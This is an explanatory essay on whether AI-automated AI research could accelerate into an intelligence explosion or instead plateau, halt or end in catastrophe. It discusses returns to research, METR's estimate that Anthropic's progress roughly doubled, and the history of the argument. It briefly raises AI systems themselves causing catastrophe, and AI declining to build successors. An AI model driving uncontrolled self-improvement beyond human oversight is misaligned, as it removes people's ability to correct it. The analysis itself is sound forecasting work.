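# Would AI-accelerated research plateau, or be stopped by a catastrophe, before reaching very large speedups?

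## What is a research speedup, and what could stop it growing?

A research speedup is how many times faster a field advances than some stated earlier pace. At 10x, a field makes in one year the progress that used to take ten. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better AI systems are better researchers, each advance could speed up the next. People disagree about how far this could compound before something stops it.

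A research speedup is an average over a period of time. If research ran at 50x for one month and at its old pace for the other eleven, it would make about five years of progress that year, which is a 5x speedup. "Very large" here means at least 10x averaged over a whole year. How fast research goes at its peak is a separate question from how much progress it makes before it slows, because the total also depends on how long the speedup lasts. Six months at 10x would produce five years of progress, while a decade at 3x would produce thirty.

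Advances in software can also feed back into AI research faster than advances in hardware. Software progress means improving AI through better algorithms, data and methods on a fixed amount of computing hardware. New software can be used in research almost at once, although training a new leading model takes about three months. Hardware is slower. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates progress in chip technology from progress in chip production. A new chip design needs many months to reach the factories and be made into a stock of chips, and a new factory takes years. Researchers often combine software and hardware in one number, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. They count its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of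 ten.

Science at large is different again, because drugs, materials and reactors need tests in the physical world. Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems better than any human might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

### A jump, then acceleration or fading, then a ceiling

Most models of AI-accelerated research share an outline, which Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) draws as a single curve. Human researchers drive progress at first. When AI systems take over their work, the pace jumps. It then either rises further or falls back, and progress eventually flattens out as the technology nears a limit.

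The jump comes with full automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of the human researchers at an AI company. Some papers call such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines ASARA as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Yet the essay's central guess is that software progress would at first run only eight times faster than in 2020–2024, within a range of 2 to 32. The speedup is smaller because ideas need testing, and the essay assumes no growth in experiment compute, the computing power used to try out research ideas rather than to run AI researchers or train the final model.

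The jump happens even if the feedback loop is weak, but the pace then falls. A strong loop leads to a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from software improvements alone, with hardware and human labour fixed.

### The feedback loop and its equation

AI systems that do research improve AI software, which provides more or better AI researchers to improve it further. This loop does not have to accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

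Forethought's essay on automated research gives the example of a system that has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output, and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. If inputs double to 400 and output also doubles, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and still grows by 1%. If output quadruples, to 80, it reinvests 8 units and grows by 2%. If output rises only to 28, growth drops to 0.7%. For most of recorded history, world population grew faster as it got larger, as in the case where output quadruples. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 140 years from 800 million, and 40 years from 3.2 billion. Then birth rates fell and growth slowed.

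Economists have a standard equation for the general case. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of progress = constant × (research effort)^λ × (technology level)^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. If it is 0.75, they make only about 1.7 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology level halves the percentage growth a given workforce can achieve. Whenever β is above zero, percentage growth falls over time if the workforce stays the same size. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by the rising number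 of researchers.

In the simplest case of full automation, all research effort is AI labour, which grows in proportion to the technology level of the software. Software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Because research effort is proportional to the technology level, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the technology level raised to the power λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, or r, is the number of times the output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The threshold for acceleration is therefore r = 1.

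One attraction of r is that people can try to measure it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that in a period of steady growth r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every twelve months while effort doubles every nine, r is 0.75. The published estimates fall on both sides of 1. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r also crosses 1 at the point where λ equals β, but the two numbers otherwise differ.)

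Chan and colleagues work through a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. Quality initially doubles every four and a half months, and its growth rate reaches ten times the initial level after eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months. By then the software is several hundred times better than at the start.

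The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β. Halving both in that example leaves r the same, but reaching the tenfold pace then takes about 32 months and about 17 doublings, which is a 130,000-fold improvement. The faster version may be unrealistic, because its λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the progress. λ is in the equation to represent duplicated work, which would have the opposite effect, and Ord's statement of the equation limits λ to 1 or less.

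The simplest case also ignores the fact that research combines thinking with experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one can replace the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input caps output, however plentiful the other becomes. Forethought's model of the size of an intelligence explosion sets the elasticity at exactly 1, so extra thinking always helps, but by less and less.

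It is also unclear what "technology level" should measure. Ord points out that a model in which software only needs less compute to run describes a labour explosion, with more copies of the same researcher but no cleverer ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) keeps the same equation for progress but separates efficiency, the amount of AI labour available, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. In that model, research effort becomes large only when both are high, because if AI cannot do a fifth of the tasks, people must still do that fifth, even with a billion copies of the AI running.

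A large speedup also does not require r to exceed 1, provided that research effort grows for some other reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the equation to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. This makes r about 0.3, so the feedback loop would fade without another source of growth. But AI labour can grow through more chips and better AI software, regardless of progress in technology generally. In one of the paper's calculations, rapid growth in AI researchers produces more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary rate within a decade, an average speedup of over 30x. The equation used has no term for how long an experiment takes, which is a serious omission for science in the physical world.

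### Why a ceiling leaves room for a large speedup

The fact that no technology improves forever doesn't rule out very large speedups, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to dismiss them. A speedup is an increase in the rate of progress, and a limit on how good AI can become doesn't determine how fast it improves before reaching that limit. Bacteria in a dish, for example, double at a steady rate for many generations before food and space run short, and their early growth shows almost no sign of the limit. Plotted over time, their numbers form an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens. Accelerating growth has the same shape with a steeper middle.

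A more distant ceiling allows more total progress and gives the pace longer to build up, so the peak speedup is higher. Forethought estimates that effective compute in AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so ten years of progress at that pace means ten orders of magnitude. If the ceiling were only three orders of magnitude away, AI systems might reach it in a month, a speedup of 36x, but the average over the year would still be 3x because progress would stop at the ceiling. Forethought guesses that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation.

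Progress usually stops accelerating well before software reaches its limit. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 2, this happens halfway through the doublings. Forethought assumes this linear decline and says it could be too aggressive or too conservative, but progress that approaches any limit smoothly must start to slow before reaching it.

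Without a ceiling, the equation with r above 1 absurdly implies that the technology level becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He thinks it will not happen because the time it takes to go once around the loop, from one AI system to its improved successor, can shrink but surely cannot fall to zero. He finds it plausible that the growth rate will climb until the loop can get no shorter, then hold steady at some high machine speed, and that the technology itself will level off only later. A speedup can therefore stop growing while the technology continues to improve many times faster than it used to.

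### From Good's argument to Chalmers's exceptions

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

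The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added a timetable in 1985. He assumed that AI researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. This result is also physically impossible, and Solomonoff's calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

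In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned the idea into an argument with explicit premises. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI above human level, and that this in turn will lead to AI far above human level. He qualified each step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that an intelligence explosion would be bad and stop the research.

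Chalmers treated the limits inside research separately, as structural obstacles. Human intelligence may already be near the maximum, or people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence produces a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, with the gain continuing to halve. In that example, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

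Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he expected the obstacles to be surmountable because small differences in ability among human designers seem to make large differences in what they build. This is more an impression than a measurement. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, he conceded that the case may depend largely on his "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. Research on r since then is in effect an attempt to measure the relationship that the thesis describes.

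His distinctions suggest three ways a speedup could end. One is a plateau, where the speedup stops growing or fades because of limits inside research, such as harder ideas, slow experiments, scarce inputs or physical limits. Chan and colleagues list four such frictions: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Shortages of money and energy are a borderline case. Chalmers discussed resource limits alongside disasters but admitted that they could equally count as a lack of capacity. They belong with the plateau because a shortage slows research from within and doesn't destroy anything.

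A catastrophe is an event that destroys or disables enough people, equipment or supply chains to stop research or set it back by years. It could be an outside event, such as a pandemic or a war, or it could come from the AI systems themselves, a possibility Chalmers said he could not exclude. The useful measure for outside events is the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a year gives a 26% chance of the event over thirty years, but less than 1.5% over the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example. An outside disaster is therefore less likely to interrupt a fast acceleration than a slow one. A shorter acceleration does not necessarily reduce the risk of disasters it causes, because that risk may depend on how much the technology changes and how little time people have to respond.

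Finally, a company or government could deliberately stop or slow the research. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation to continue or a motivation to stop, including in AI systems that decline to build their own successors. But when he raised the issue with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not step in, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first.

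A plateau, a catastrophe and a halt could look similar on a graph of progress for a while, each a steep line that flattens, but their consequences differ. After a plateau, existing technology remains in use, and further gains take more effort than before. A catastrophe may eliminate the laboratories and the people who knew how to run them. A halt leaves the laboratories, the people and any remaining returns to research intact, so the acceleration could resume as soon as someone lifted or broke the order to stop.

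## How much has AI sped up research so far?

The best-documented speedup so far is about twofold, at a single company. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, interviewed researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reviewed its internal training records, figures on computing power and test scores of unreleased models. They published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

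Much of this rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because this is an average over about a year, it can be compared directly with a 10x speedup, and it is about a fifth as large. Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7x, in its Haiku 5.5 technical report. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had trained but not released.

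METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. For a rise from 1x to 2x, that would make AI's own contribution a speedup of about 1.8x. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions are still smaller.

If training compute kept growing at the same rate while the total pace doubled, software progress must have more than doubled. Across the industry, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and one common estimate is that software efficiency has tripled each year. At those rates, software contributed about two-fifths of the earlier yearly growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. To double the total pace by itself, software progress would have had to become about three times as fast.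 This assumes that Anthropic resembled the industry and that the index rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute.

### Doubts about the doubling

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

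The index has weaknesses too, as METR acknowledges. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and AI may have improved more on these than on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Some critics doubt the explanation more than the number. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions two sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. It reports objections that the public version lacks rigour and that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR's finding about compute only partly answers the second objection, because it concerns the growth of training compute. Anthropic could have greatly increased the compute it uses for experiments, or for running AI researchers, without contradicting METR.

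Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private figures. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models of July 2026 may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such acceleration. A few days before METR published its review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

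In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress has not accelerated, apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That argument is much harder to defend if unreleased models are counted.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Other figures are much higher than 2x because they measure the amount of code written rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of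 quality.

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much eight times the code would increase a researcher's total output. Coding is only part of the job, so the answer depends on how much of a researcher's time it used to take and how well extra code can substitute for other work. If coding took half the time and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Every model METR tried gave more than 2x. All of them assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful. Many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

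Code can also be correct and well written but add little to research. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic lists this among the work that nobody would have done otherwise, so it did not save the company four years of research. Measured speed goes up when people do extra tasks because AI makes them quick, even if the tasks were not worth doing before, so METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about value as well as speed. The workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

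Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. In informal polls in October, users of the latest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic survey revealed little about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

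Controlled trials would normally show how much AI speeds up research, but they are becoming harder to run. In a 2025 METR trial, AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. When METR repeated the trial, developers who expected a lot from AI were less likely to take part, and the data left out the tasks AI would have helped with most. METR (2026) therefore considers its newer estimate a likely lower bound on AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

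Even an accurate estimate of each researcher's speedup could overstate the company's, because a researcher who does three times as much work still needs chips to test the results and colleagues to check them. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code. A company could therefore speed up only twofold even if its individual researchers sped up much more.

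### What AI can do without help

AI is strongest where someone else has set the goal and the score is easy to compute. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This doesn't mean that Anthropic could train its large models 52 times faster, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and engineers have already heavily optimised the code for large models.

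Anthropic also tried a more open problem, how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

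Models' judgement about what to do next is improving more slowly. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had set off on an unhelpful detour, and asked several models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

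OpenAI's models do worse on the company's own research tasks than most benchmarks would suggest. In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's data on these tasks, grouped by how long a person would need for them. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam estimated that their success rate falls to 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, and that this length had changed little by July. On METR's standard coding tasks, Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time at a task length of three hours. Naam also cites Anthropic's index of AI's role in its research, in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

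The two sets of tasks differ, as Naam says, so the gap may partly reflect what each company or tester chose to measure. A low rate of unaided success also doesn't rule out a large speedup. A model that does two hours of work but needs one correction from a person hasn't succeeded unaided, but it has still saved most of the two hours. The OpenAI data suggest that a laboratory without people is some way off, since it would have to complete many such tasks in sequence, some of them weeks long, with nobody to correct the mistakes.

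### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

A twofold speedup could be a one-off gain from a useful tool or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, multiplies three numbers to estimate which it is. If the product is above 1, software progress accelerates even without more staff or chips.

The first number is r, the returns to research. Software efficiency and the inputs to research, mainly people and compute for experiments, have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1.

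The second is the effect of better software on the Epoch index. Scores rise by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, and the calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

The third is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. Nobody has measured this, so Cunningham and his co-authors calculated the value needed for each doubling of software efficiency to come as quickly as the last, which is about 15% if r is 1. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling would roughly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

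The actual value can only be roughly estimated. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from using AI. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%. The loop would then have a little over half the threshold strength. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than tenfold gain from the same 16 points.

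A loop of that strength can still speed up research a good deal. If its strength is 0.56, as 9% a point implies, a 1% gain in software efficiency leads to another 0.56% through better AI researchers, then another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If staff and chips kept increasing at their old rate, software progress would level off at a little over twice its speed without the loop. METR's twofold speedup is therefore not evidence that the loop sustains itself. By the same arithmetic, a lasting 10x speedup would need a strength of 0.9, unless staff or chips also grew faster.

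The result is sensitive to its inputs, and plausible changes to them could raise or lower it. Employees reported the fourfold gain, which is very likely an overestimate according to the paper, and it applies only to human work. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model, by one estimate. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The loop would then have less than a fifth of the strength it needs.

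But software efficiency may be growing much faster than threefold a year. The paper cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. With the other inputs unchanged, that would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to around 7% a point, which the 9% estimate exceeds. With both changes, the loop has about 40% of the strength it needs. The central estimate puts AI research below the threshold, but the calculation is too uncertain to show which side it is on now.

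It is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The polls at Anthropic also suggest a rising gain, though METR considers them very weak evidence. If the reported gain did double between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model, and the two models are no more than four or five points apart, that step alone would reach the 15% threshold.

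Naam is more pessimistic about the loop and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He assumes that returns diminish at every step of improving AI, and would keep diminishing even if AI systems did all the research. By the arithmetic above, a loop with a tenth to a fifth of the required strength would speed up software progress by only 11% to 25%, much less than the speedup METR attributes to AI.

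Both could still be right if much of AI's contribution came from a change in how companies use their compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Moving compute from other uses to running AI researchers speeds up research even if the loop is weak. However, a company can do this only until it has little compute left to move, and it must keep some for experiments.

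One of Naam's arguments, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. He was writing in September, and the figures METR published two months later, which include unreleased models, have weakened that argument. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but point out that each unit of it has cost more than the last, so higher spending may explain part of the faster pace.

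Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects models to improve at AI research as suddenly as they did at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had been credited with solving a famous open problem. Patel thinks the two fields are alike because both contain many modest discoveries that persistence can find. Naam's essay suggests the objection that many ideas about AI have to be tested in a training run, whereas a computer can check a proof almost at once, which gives a model unlimited practice. Patel's comparison is most convincing for the parts of AI research that have a quick and reliable test.

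It is also unclear whether many AI researchers working at once can substitute for better ones. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. He finds that extra agents get through a list of problems faster but do little to help solve harder ones, and that their benefit on harder problems often shrinks very quickly as more are added. He acknowledges that there are few such experiments.

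Acceleration could also be real but brief if AI speeds up only some of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves, and improving that process further doesn't help. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and his co-authors call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve whatever limits the remaining work. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making existing models run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of model. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed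 several times during the review, and it says it has no confidence in that conclusion.

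## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers?

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, because people find the easiest improvements first. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for four decades, but by the end they needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues, who draw on the same work, add that agriculture and drug development have also needed substantially more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

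Some of the decline may come from changes in who does research rather than from ideas getting harder to find. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so average ability falls as the workforce grows. If so, 18 times as many researchers did less than 18 times as much research, and the headcount overstates how quickly ideas got harder to find. Copies of an AI system are all equally able, so an AI workforce could grow without lowering average ability, although the copies could still duplicate one another's work.

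Even the full eighteenfold rise in research effort doesn't imply that a feedback loop would fade. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four. That puts r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, at about 5. If chips had been able to do the research, each doubling in transistors would have added far more research capacity than the next doubling needed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar figures for the cost of computing, about 7 for hardware historically and 5 for graphics chips, though it says both may be too high. For technology as a whole, the calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put r at only 0.3. The value for AI software could be anywhere between these extremes.

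### More researchers, harder papers

Forethought illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

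If the number of papers needed instead rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and even an endless series of them would be over within eight months. The dividing line between the slowing and accelerating cases is a doubling of the papers needed each time. The value of r is about 0.63 in the slowing case and about 1.7 in the accelerating case.

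The real workforce would start out much larger than one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. That works out to 20 million AI researchers, a figure Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

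This assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. But their running costs would fall as software improved. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

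### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has seen AI systems do all the research at an AI company, so people estimate r from the period when humans did it. They compare how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. They usually measure efficiency by how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test, and they measure effort by counting researchers or papers.

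Forethought makes a rough estimate of this kind for computer algorithms in general. The median algorithm for problems with large datasets became 28% more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That makes r about 4. Forethought recommends taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt", and one reason for caution is that most programmers don't work on better algorithms.

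Estimates for particular fields are generally lower. Epoch AI studied computer vision, where the computing power needed to train an equally good model halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Its central estimate of r for this field was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one type of logic problem.

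Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), using published papers as a proxy for research effort. They studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Only the 90% range for language models was entirely above 1, at 1.1 to 3.2. The range was 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning.

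Their second method gives a lower r for language models. Counting papers misses much of the research done inside companies, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year, so their estimate of r is just below 1.

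All of these figures describe a world in which hardware was growing and people had only partly explored what software could do. Forethought's first essay guessed that r is between 1 and 4 in such a world, and between 0.5 and 2 if the hardware stays fixed. Forethought's later model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
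|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models possible | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, count too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get easy gains from each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

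The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median of 1.2 to three times the median. These figures imply about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate after the initial jump.

A value near 1.2 is therefore the result of several large corrections that happen to nearly cancel. The most important is the doubling for capability, because without it the others give an r of about 0.6, and the loop fades. Forethought bases the doubling on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying r by about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Neither comes close to measuring how much better an AI researcher becomes when its training becomes more efficient.

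### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Research effort is hard to count because ideas move between fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. A count of language papers alone would miss that work, but adding all computer vision papers would include many that did nothing for language models. Ho and Whitfill face the same difficulty with their figures for OpenAI, since its staff also build on research done elsewhere. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

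There is even less data on efficiency. For chess programs, researchers have ratings from many different years, but for language models Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate. They therefore had to assume that software improved at a constant pace, although they note that progress may have sped up with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

Better software is also hard to separate from bigger hardware. Some improvements help only when a company trains very large models, so people may credit software with gains that depended on growing hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older models with and without individual innovations. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on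 scale. A company that stopped adding hardware would keep its existing gains but lose the part of the growth that came from moving to larger scales, so r would be lower than the historical data suggest.

Most estimates measure how efficiently a model can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained model can be used. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both. They also say r could be higher than estimated, partly because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in capability could be worth more than a count of researchers implies.

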